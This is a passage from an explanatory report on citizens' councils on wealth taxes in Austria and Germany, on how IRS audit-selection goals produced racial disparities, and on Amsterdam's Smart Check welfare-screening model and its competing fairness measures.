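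Members did learn. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that members were 31 percentage points more likely than unselected volunteers to choose the 40–49 per cent bracket. Members also agreed with one another about how to design a tax much more than the volunteers did. Both differences remained in a survey eight months later, although only 56 per cent of members answered it.

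Taking part in the council did not make people more favourable to taxing wealth. On a scale from 0 (rejects both a wealth tax and an inheritance tax) to 1 (wants both), volunteers who were not selected averaged 0.93, and membership changed this by 0.0002. The general population averaged 0.76, so most of the gap between the council and the country came from who had volunteered. Quotas made the council closely match Austria in age, income, education and region, but not in views on tax.

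The study also gives reason to doubt one of the evaluation's positive findings. Haselmayer and Schindler reported that the share of members active in a party, association or citizens' initiative rose from 8 to 32 per cent, and credited the council. Disslbacher and colleagues combined several kinds of political activity and found no increase compared with the volunteers who weren't selected. The measures differ, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but without a comparison group, a rise over a few months is weak evidence that the council caused it.

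The control group had weaknesses too. Only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers agreed to take part in the research. The team also says it registered the experiment in advance, but *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, 2024) dates the registration to 25 June 2024, nine days after the members' second survey closed. The researchers may still have written down their predictions before they analysed the answers. They expected support for wealth taxes to rise and reported that it didn't, which makes it less likely that they fitted the predictions to the data.

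### Forty people in Erfurt

The German project grew out of a 2023 feasibility study by Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a group that campaigns for tax justice. In Robert Bosch Stiftung's *How a citizens' council could contribute to tax justice*, the study's co-author Christoph Trautvetter argued that many Germans wanted more fairness but found it hard to turn this into concrete demands, because they could not see how taxes and budgets work. A citizens' assembly would give them time to learn, which a referendum would not. Trautvetter thought parliament would very likely refuse to convene one and suggested that civil society groups could do so instead.

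Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit joined with the Bund der Steuerzahler, a taxpayers' association that campaigns against high taxes and wasteful spending, and Mehr Demokratie, which promotes direct democracy and citizens' assemblies, for the project. Three foundations paid for it.

The German debate opened with an online stage from 24 March to 4 May 2025, when anyone could make proposals and vote on other people's. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' debate* (2025) states that more than 18,000 people submitted proposals and cast around 330,000 votes. *Citizens' debate* (2025), on a website about citizens' assemblies, uses almost the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. If all 18,000 people had made a proposal, each proposal would have received about 18 votes on average, which is very few for ranking them. More plausibly, 18,000 people took part and many only voted.

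The online votes revealed three large groups. One favoured the market, another favoured redistribution, and the third was sceptical and sided with one or the other depending on the issue. A single number for inequality aversion would describe the third group badly, since its members do not hold a consistent position halfway between the other two.

For the meetings in Erfurt, the organisers invited 2,000 residents of ten towns and cities, and 100 applied. Volunteers also knocked on doors to reach people who had ignored the letter. An algorithm then chose 40 members, using quotas that included party preference and attitudes to tax. In principle, these quotas were a better way to balance opinions than Austria's single question about fairness. But Germany had only two and a half applicants for every place, compared with 28 in Austria. If a quarter of Germans held some view and only six of the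 100 applicants shared it, the algorithm could not have filled a quarter of the 40 places with people who held that view.

| | Austria 2024 | Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Convened by | One heiress | Three campaign groups |
| Invited | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Applied | 1,424 | 100 |
| Members | 50 | 40 |
| Pay | €1,200 per weekend | €600 in total |
| Meetings | Six weekends | Eight days in two blocks |
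| Power | Gave away €25 million | Made recommendations |

### Guidelines that became taxes

The German organisers wanted members to identify conflicts, use individual proposals as examples, and produce values-based guidelines for tax policy rather than a fixed list of recommendations. This was close to the division between ends and means, with citizens supplying the values and politicians the policies.

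In the published results, however, members called for a one-off levy of 10 per cent on large liquid assets, payable over ten years, and for an inheritance tax that takes effect earlier for heirs to large estates and companies. They wanted pensions of up to 1,500 euros a month to be tax-free, civil servants' pensions to move into the general scheme, and universal health insurance to replace private insurance. They also asked for consistent prosecution of tax avoidance and a binding say for the public in major spending decisions.

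Part of the reason may be the question the members had to answer. The feasibility study had proposed "how much inequality can democracy tolerate?", which is a question about aims. In Erfurt the members discussed who should pay for what the state does, which naturally leads to a list of taxes. With a different question, they might have said more about aims. Trautvetter had hoped that an assembly would define how much inequality society accepts, but the published list does not.

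The members may also have had good reasons for going into detail. A guideline such as "the strongest shoulders should carry the most" does not commit politicians to any particular policy, so someone who distrusts them will prefer to ask for a specific figure, such as 10 per cent. The Austrian members often expressed this distrust in their interviews, and it is a sensible response to the problem, discussed earlier, of keeping experts and officials faithful to the public's aims.

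The levy also contains value judgments that are hard to express without it. The members chose liquid assets, which owners can easily sell, and so spared people whose wealth is in a house or a family business. They also reduced the burden in any one year by spreading the payments over ten years. A household with 5 million euros in shares and savings would owe 500,000 euros in all, or 1 per cent of that sum each year, and would probably still be rich at the end. The members apparently wanted the wealthy to contribute without having to sell a home or a firm, and did not aim to make wealth equal.

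One Austrian member's story shows how ends and means can affect each other. She had been glad that Austria had no inheritance tax because she imagined losing most of a 100,000-euro legacy to it. At the council she learned that such a tax could start at a much higher amount and leave most people untouched, and she came to support it. Her idea of fairness may not have changed, but asking only about her values would not have revealed her view of the tax.

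### Whether the organisers steered the result

Critics can argue that the organisers of such bodies get the answer they want, and plenty of evidence from Austria supports this charge. Engelhorn wanted wealth taxes, and the invitation told people so. The word *Rückverteilung* literally means "distributing back", which suggests that the money once belonged to society. About 40 per cent of members who answered the second survey would at least partly have liked to hear other experts, and roughly one in ten thought the moderators sometimes tried to influence discussions with their own opinions. The members also greatly admired Engelhorn.

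The one-million-euro threshold is the most suspicious detail. Haselmayer and Schindler asked the organisers and experts why so many members had come to prefer it and searched the interviews for clues, but found no explanation. Disslbacher and colleagues point out that the council's website had presented this design before members repeatedly discussed it. Good arguments may have persuaded the members, or they may have settled on the round number they had seen most often.

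In the organisers' defence, Engelhorn appeared only briefly and had no say over the money. About 90 per cent of members called the experts' talks balanced, and support for wealth taxes didn't rise compared with the volunteers who stayed at home. That last point counts for less because support, already at 0.93 out of 1, could hardly have risen. It could have fallen if the members had heard strong arguments against such taxes, but the study cannot show whether different speakers would have had that effect. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

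A shift towards equality does not prove that anyone steered the group. *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* reports that laboratory participants became more egalitarian after ten minutes of written discussion, although no heiress or lectures were involved.

Germany had a better safeguard because a taxpayers' association helped organise the debate. If the association had a real say over the speakers and materials, the tax justice campaigners could not have invited only people who agreed with them. A call for a levy on large fortunes is more striking from a body with such a sponsor than from one convened by a campaigner for wealth taxes. Still, the association's role doesn't mean it endorsed the conclusions. The published summary omits the level of support for each recommendation and the minority's views. Complaints about government waste were prominent in the online stage,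 yet the summary lists no spending cuts, and readers can't tell whether the members rejected them or the organisers left them out.

A government could combine the strengths of both projects by recruiting from a large pool of well-paid volunteers, as Austria did, and having organisations with opposing views agree on the question and the speakers, as the German alliance made possible. It should also survey the volunteers it turns away. A government that wants a particular tax has the same conflict of interest as Engelhorn.

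### Power over money, but not over tax

The Austrian members had final authority over the 25 million euros because the money was in a trust. They had no authority over taxation. Three of the five parties then in parliament opposed taxes on wealth, and Austria still had neither a wealth tax nor an inheritance tax when Disslbacher and colleagues published their study in October 2025. The German organisers took their members' recommendations to politicians responsible for tax and finance, who were free to ignore them.

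Tax reforms often take years, so it is too early to say that either body failed to influence policy. But neither had the link to a legislature that Lafont's argument requires, and the wider public knew little about how they worked. Among Austrians who had heard of the Good Council, only a quarter knew that Engelhorn had not picked the members herself. Haselmayer found that 55 per cent considered it independent and 41 per cent representative, while 36 per cent called it a media show. People on the left rated it more highly than people in the centre or on the right. If a similar body chose the goal of a tax system, many of its opponents would probably start by doubting that its members had been selected fairly.

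### What a programmer could use

Some of these conclusions would go into a tax optimiser easily. The Austrian threshold is a constraint. If *w* is a household's wealth and *t* the tax rate, the tax is

*T* = *t* × max(0, *w* − 1,000,000),

so nobody with less than a million pays anything. The German members' tax-free pension of 1,500 euros a month works the same way.

But the threshold is weak evidence of how much equality the members wanted, because the survey question did not cover the tax rate, *t*. A household with 3 million euros would pay 20,000 a year at 1 per cent and 100,000 at 5 per cent, and the members' answers are consistent with either rate. One million was also the highest threshold on offer, so anyone who would have preferred two million had to choose between one million and no tax at all, which may explain some of the agreement.

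The members came closer to stating a goal when 28 of the 31 compared said the richest 1 per cent should own much less. An optimiser would need a target share, but the survey had no question about one. The choice of data would then matter as much as the target. If the council had chosen 30 per cent, the goal would already be met according to the international series, and a system using that series would do nothing. If the true share were 45 per cent, a system using the corrected estimates would have to cut it by a third.

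The sums that members granted reflected bargaining, fatigue and the organisations they happened to know, so a larger sum for housing than for the environment does not show that members gave housing a higher priority. Even a careful group might give less to a cause it values more, if a small grant is enough to meet the need.

Other conclusions don't belong in the objective function. Universal health insurance would change who pays, but people may also want it because it treats patients as equals, which a measure of income would miss. The demand for a binding say in major spending concerns who should write the objective function.

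The levy is the hardest to translate. A programmer could require the system to include it, or could drop it and keep the apparent reasons for it, such as a higher weight on poorer households and a rule that nobody has to sell a home to pay tax. The organisers could have found out which was right by asking members whether they would accept a different tax that raised the same money from equally rich people, also without forced sales. Members who said yes would have been treating the levy as a means, so the system could search for a better one, while the others would have had to explain what else they wanted from the levy.

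## Choosing whom to audit: the goals inside US tax enforcement

The citizens' bodies in Austria and Germany discussed who should pay which taxes. A tax authority also has to decide whose returns to check. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models to help with this since the 1970s, and officials inside the agency chose what the models should detect. For years hardly anyone could have known that this choice affected Black taxpayers differently from others, because the IRS doesn't record race.

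In an audit, the IRS asks a taxpayer to back up the figures on a return. It conducts about 70 per cent of audits by letter and the rest through interviews or visits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, describe several ways the IRS chooses returns to audit. Simple rules flag some, and staff pick others by hand. In some programs, a model gives each return a risk score and the IRS starts with the highest. The agency keeps the details secret so that people can't tailor their returns to avoid an audit.

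In recent years, at least 40 per cent of audits of individuals have been of returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. This credit tops up the earnings of about 31 million low- and middle-income households at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014, a family with three children could receive up to $6,143, but each child had to be a relative who lived with the claimant for more than half the year. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the returns claiming the credit that the IRS audited in 2014. It scores returns using birth and custody records, among other data, and no official reviews its selections. The IRS usually holds back the refund until the audit is over, and it generally refuses the credit if the claimant doesn't answer the audit letter.

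Black, Elzayn and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) that in 2014 the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than any other group except those earning nearly $1 million. But the agency's own random audits show that underreporting becomes more common as income rises, and that the underreported amounts are largest in the top tenth of incomes.

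### Two taxpayers and four goals

Two accurate models can select different people for audit if they predict different things. Ana and Ben are invented taxpayers who both claim the credit. There is an 80 per cent chance that Ana claimed a nephew who lived with her for only five months, in which case she received $1,000 too much. Ben is self-employed, and there is a 25 per cent chance that he hid income. If he did, he owes $10,000 in tax on that income and $2,000 in credit he shouldn't have received, for a total of $12,000.

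Elzayn and colleagues estimate that a typical audit of a credit claimant costs the IRS about $23 in examiners' time, or $370 if the claimant has a substantial business.

| Goal | Ana | Ben | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of an error | 80% | 25% | Ana |
| Most overclaimed credit, on average | $800 | $500 | Ana |
| Most unpaid tax of every kind, on average | $800 | $3,000 | Ben |
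| Most unpaid tax per dollar of audit cost | $35 | $8 | Ana |

Each goal sounds like a sensible instruction to a tax inspector. Even the last one has a strong argument, because the IRS could write to 16 people like Ana for the cost of auditing Ben and expect to find $12,800 in total.

### Whether a return is wrong or how much is owed

Black and colleagues compared models that predict an error with models that predict an amount. They used about 72,000 line-by-line audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Each model ranked the returns, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644 per cent, the IRS's average rate in those years, or 1,125,000 audits a year nationwide.

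They also tried four fairness rules on a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. In the results below, an error means someone understated their tax by more than $200.

| Model | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model like the IRS's older ones, predicts errors | $6.07bn | 12.8% |
| Random forest, predicts errors | $3.05bn | 3.5% |
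| Same, with equal audit rates for all income groups | $2.75bn | 8.0% |
| Same, with equal audit rates for all who underreport | $0.69bn | 12.4% |
| Same, with equal rates for those who underreport and for those who don't | $0.53bn | 13.6% |
| Same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | $3.00bn | 4.0% |
| Random forest, predicts the amount owed | $10.22bn | 23.3% |

The random forest that predicted errors did so better than the simple model, but its audits found half as much money. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth. High earners make more errors, but theirs are harder to predict, so a model that ranks people by their predicted probability of error will tend to pass them over.

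Two of the fairness rules cost about 80 per cent of the revenue, and the rule requiring equal audit rates cost 10 per cent. But that rule didn't produce equal rates, because the researchers applied it in training and the model then had to pick a tiny fraction of returns. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises cost only $50 million, but the system met this rule with as little lost revenue as it could, by applying the same audit rate to every income decile from the fourth upwards.

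A model that predicted the amount owed shifted audits towards people with high incomes without any fairness rule, and more than tripled the revenue. It also selected about 262,000 people who had made no significant error, compared with 39,000 under the model that predicted errors. The audits would have cost $500 million, four times what the researchers estimate the IRS was spending.

When Black and colleagues instead fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the best return per dollar, nearly all of them fell on people with low incomes. These audits would find an estimated $21.1 billion in unpaid tax. That figure is probably too high, because the estimates of unpaid tax come from exhaustive research audits, while the estimates of cost come from ordinary audits, many of which are letters about a single issue. The costs also leave out the taxpayer's time and the weeks without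 a refund.

### How researchers estimated race

Elzayn and colleagues worked with 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black, because public records show how common each name is among Black Americans and who lives in each area. Someone with a probability of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. In symbols,

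Black audit rate = (sum of *b* × *Y*) / (sum of *b*),

where *b* is the probability and *Y* is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't.

By this estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others, a ratio of 2.9. The true ratio is probably higher. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race. Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS had audited those who were Black more often, and the formula misses that difference.

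A second method fits a straight line to the relationship between the probability that a taxpayer is Black and the audit rate, and gives a ratio of 4.7. This is probably an overestimate, because a name or address that suggests a Black taxpayer may also go with a low income, which attracts audits regardless of race. The true ratio should therefore lie between 2.9 and 4.7.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. Together, these differences account for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the researchers' main breakdown. Around 70 per cent of the gap arises among claimants, where the IRS audited Black people at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts, so a difference in how much claimants owed doesn't fully explain it.

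### Wrongly claimed credits or all unpaid tax

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 per cent of claimants, the share the IRS audited. They again used the random research audits, so they knew what each person owed. The rates below come from the more cautious method of estimating race.

| Basis for choosing audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
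|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted unpaid tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| True unpaid tax of every kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the goal reversed the racial disparity in audits, even with the same type of model and the same number of audits. A model designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others, while one designed to find all unpaid tax selected them about a quarter as often as others.

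The two goals lead auditors to different kinds of misreporting. Large credit errors usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The researchers estimate that 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns contained such an error, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants'. The rules may contribute to this gap. An adult generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The largest total tax debts belong to business owners who hide so much income that they seem poor enough for the credit, and who are disproportionately not Black.

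Poor predictions made the gap wider. Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have selected Black claimants more often, but by 1.1 percentage points instead of about 1.8. The birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name, which may make valid claims look suspicious. Better records could narrow the gap, but not close it if the goal were still to find overclaimed credits.

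The IRS keeps its exact formula for selecting audits secret, so the evidence that it targeted overclaimed credits is indirect. Government documents describe this as the aim of the Dependent Database, and a simulation with that aim produced nearly the same disparity as the real audits.

### Why the IRS looked for credits

Cost is the most practical reason. If the IRS audited the same number of claimants but looked for all unpaid tax, the share of audited claimants with substantial businesses would rise from 3 to 93 per cent, and examination costs would rise almost tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but a unit that audits by letter can't quickly switch to examining business accounts. In the short run, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

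Politicians had also asked for strict enforcement. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for closer checks. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the credit's improper payment rate at 24 per cent in 2020 and 32 per cent in 2022, and attributes many of these payments to honest mistakes. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), such figures led Congress and two government watchdogs to press for more audits of claimants.

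Legislators had publicly demanded stricter enforcement, and this pressure explains the choice better than any legal duty does. The law effectively requires some research audits to measure errors in the credit, but Elzayn and colleagues say Congress does not compel the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Officials decided how to turn the legislators' demand into a prediction target, and they could have met it in part by looking for claimants who hid business income.

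### What the IRS changed

An order President Biden signed on his first day in office made this research possible. According to Stanford HAI, the order told agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity, and Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on anonymous tax data. The first version of the study came out in January 2023.

In May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged the apparent disparity in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023) reproduces. Werfel said the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overpayments" and promised that it would never use estimates of race to select individuals.

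By September, the agency's own research had supported the general findings. The IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce letter audits of several credits, had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other selection methods. The following May, Fortune (2024) quoted Werfel saying that the agency had dramatically reduced credit audits and changed how it selected them.

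Fewer credit audits should narrow the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and everyone else, even if the selection among claimants stays as unequal as before. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity reported in September 2024 that it didn't have the data to judge whether the new scoring had made that selection fairer.

### Fewer auditors and more AI

In 2025, President Trump's order to end federal diversity programs disrupted the Treasury Equity Hub, which studied whether the department's policies reached all Americans. The hub's director warned in Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Equity Hub Caught in Trump's DEI Crosshairs (Podcast)* (2025) that losing the team could hurt further research on racial disparities in tax enforcement.

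The IRS also lost many of its auditors. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that it had 17,517 audit and collection staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in the year to September 2025. According to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), the division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March 2025 through the end of that fiscal year. A search for all unpaid tax would find self-employed people with hidden income, but a better goal would have achieved little in that division while it was not starting audits.

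One year's revenue is an imperfect measure because many audits take years. Treasury officials told Reuters that revenue from all enforcement rose 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald).

By October 2026, the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year with little change in its total staff, and its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that 65 of them were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. In September 2026, Cohn reported hundreds of uses, some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for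 risks (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

With fewer skilled auditors, the IRS has more reason to rely on audits by letter, which are cheap, and this could push audits back towards low-income taxpayers. AI could counter that shift by making complex returns cheaper to examine. In 2023 the IRS said AI tools had helped it identify 75 of the country's largest partnerships as audit targets. But software can't replace auditors completely. FedScoop reports that an IRS official told GAO the agency might shelve one audit-selection model because it lacked the staff to conduct the audits. Other officials worried that fewer audits would leave less data for training models.

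### What a lay panel could have decided

The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) was the closest thing to a public panel on these questions, but its members were people such as a former mayor of Philadelphia, a Georgetown professor and the heads of community organisations. The committee did show that people can test an agency's explanation without reading code. IRS staff had blamed the racial disparity in audits partly on dishonest tax preparers, and estimated that Black people made up 26 per cent of claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20 per cent of all claimants. The committee said it could not verify the claim. Simple arithmetic supports its doubts, because if the IRS had audited only those preparers' clients, chosen at random, it would have audited Black claimants at about 1.4 times the rate of others, far below the actual ratio.

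A panel of ordinary citizens could have decided whether a dollar of overclaimed credit matters more than a dollar of tax on hidden income, and by how much. Some members might think it does, because the government has paid that money out and the credit needs public trust to survive. If a credit dollar counts *w* times as much, Ana's score is 800*w* and Ben's is 2,500 + 500*w*, so Ana comes first only if *w* is above about 8.3. Looking only for overclaimed credits treats *w* as infinite, which few people would probably accept after seeing these two cases.

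The panel could also have judged how many honest people the IRS should audit to find more unpaid tax. In Black and colleagues' simulations, predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead of whether a return had errors brought in about $32,000 extra for each additional person audited without a significant error. Citizens can also judge whether audit rates may fall as income rises. Specialists should choose between types of model, but the panel should see the results, because the more accurate error-predicting models moved audits away from high earners.

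To decide well, members would have needed to know the likely revenue, cost and audit rates by income under each goal. They would also have needed to know that an audit can freeze a poor family's refund and that the IRS generally treats a failure to reply as a reason to refuse the credit. The need for secrecy didn't have to prevent an informed decision, because the IRS can publish a model's goal without revealing which details on a return raise the return's score.

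The racial effect would have been much harder to anticipate. A panel that met in 2010 might in good faith have chosen to pursue overclaimed credits, since no one had yet produced reliable estimates of audit rates by race. It would have needed someone to test the options for such effects first, as Amsterdam did with a welfare screening model, and a chance to reconsider when better evidence appeared. It still could not have adopted some remedies, because Congress sets the agency's budget and decides who may claim a child.

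## Amsterdam's welfare screening model and the citizens who advised against it

Officials inside the IRS chose what its audit models should detect, but when Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, officials explained it to an advisory council that included people on benefits. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city removed some of the data the council had objected to, tried the model on real applicants the following year, and abandoned it after seeing the results.

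Work on the model, called Smart Check (Slimme Check), began in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed more to keep people out of debt than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

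### How the model worked

Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay an applicant's payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which grew out of a joint investigation by Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

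Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first step, and people would still make every later decision. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

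The model was an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, this type of model learns a separate curve for each piece of information about a person and adds up the results:

score = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅).

Here *c* is a starting value and each *x* is one of Smart Check's 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. Staff could therefore see how much each input raised or lowered a score. The model converted the total into a risk score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity.

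The curves came from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor guide to ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of all recipients. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

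### The council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had at most 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Unlike a mini-public, which represents the whole population, the council represented the people whom welfare policy affects. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of the project, credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use.

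City staff presented the model in the autumn of 2021 and took questions. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory, and to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the model was disproportionate.

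Rough arithmetic helps to judge that last objection. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent, and caseworkers would send about 70 to the investigators. A perfect model would spare about 40 people an investigation, but the city would have to score all 1,000. The city could fairly reply that caseworkers already read every application, but they can look for something wrong in the application itself, while the model scores applicants based on what investigators found about other people with similar characteristics. Some people will object to being scored this way however accurate the model is.

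The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The developers cut the number of variables and dropped age. By the time the city went ahead, the council had stopped taking part.

### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to treat groups fairly, so it had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports compared four measures, using results for the original model.

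| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those flagged did nothing wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of those who did nothing wrong does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

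On three of the measures, the model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants. But its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms people, so every group should bear the same share of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and revealed too little about its effects on vulnerable groups.

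The measures conflict because they are connected. If *b* is the share of a group whose applications really need investigating, then

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *b*).

The figures in the table imply that *b* was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had corrected the model so that it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch. The two measures can't both be equal across groups unless *b* is the same for each group or the model wrongly flags no one.

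A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A perfect model would close every gap in the table except the one in the share of people flagged. But a city that can't make its model much more accurate has to choose which gaps to narrow. People who have never seen the formula can say whether the burden should be equal among all applicants or only among those who did nothing wrong. Their answer would determine whether the corrected model above counts as fair.

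### Correcting the training data

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts checked the original model. They had run it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and staff had reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

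The analysts corrected this by reweighting the past cases, so that some counted more than others when the model learned from them. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating (the figures are invented). If each of the 40 labelled Western cases counts 1.25 times and each of the other 60 counts 0.83 times, both sets add up to about 50. For the non-Western applicants, the 60 labelled cases count 0.83 times each and the other 40 count 1.25 times each. The model then learns from data in which both groups are labelled as worth investigating equally often. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same sets of cases.

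The weights help correct the data if caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants. But if those applicants really had made more errors, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, the weights hide a real difference. The past labels could not show which explanation was right, because they recorded the caseworkers' own judgments.

The correction made false positive shares, the city's chosen measure, almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other people. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. A city spokesperson later said that the city had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

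Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials about this kind of problem, writing that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. A bias test covers only the groups someone has thought to list. The Participation Council might have helped here, since Anke van der Vliet, one of its longtime members, had co-founded a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

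### Two accounts of the pilot

The city ran its pilot from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse Reports says the live use ran from June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. Published accounts of the results conflict.

Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive because the evaluators could not determine whether the model discriminated. It gives no figures.

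Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the original model. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. If that is right, the number of false positives must have risen too. For example, if 45 per cent of investigations find a problem, about 38 out of 70 investigations would find nothing, and so would 55 out of 100.

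The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it includes figures and an explanation. The model had learned from cases where more than half the people needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have fixed that. The journalists' evidence also has weaknesses. Privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. It's also unclear how well anyone could compare the model with caseworkers, because Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process.

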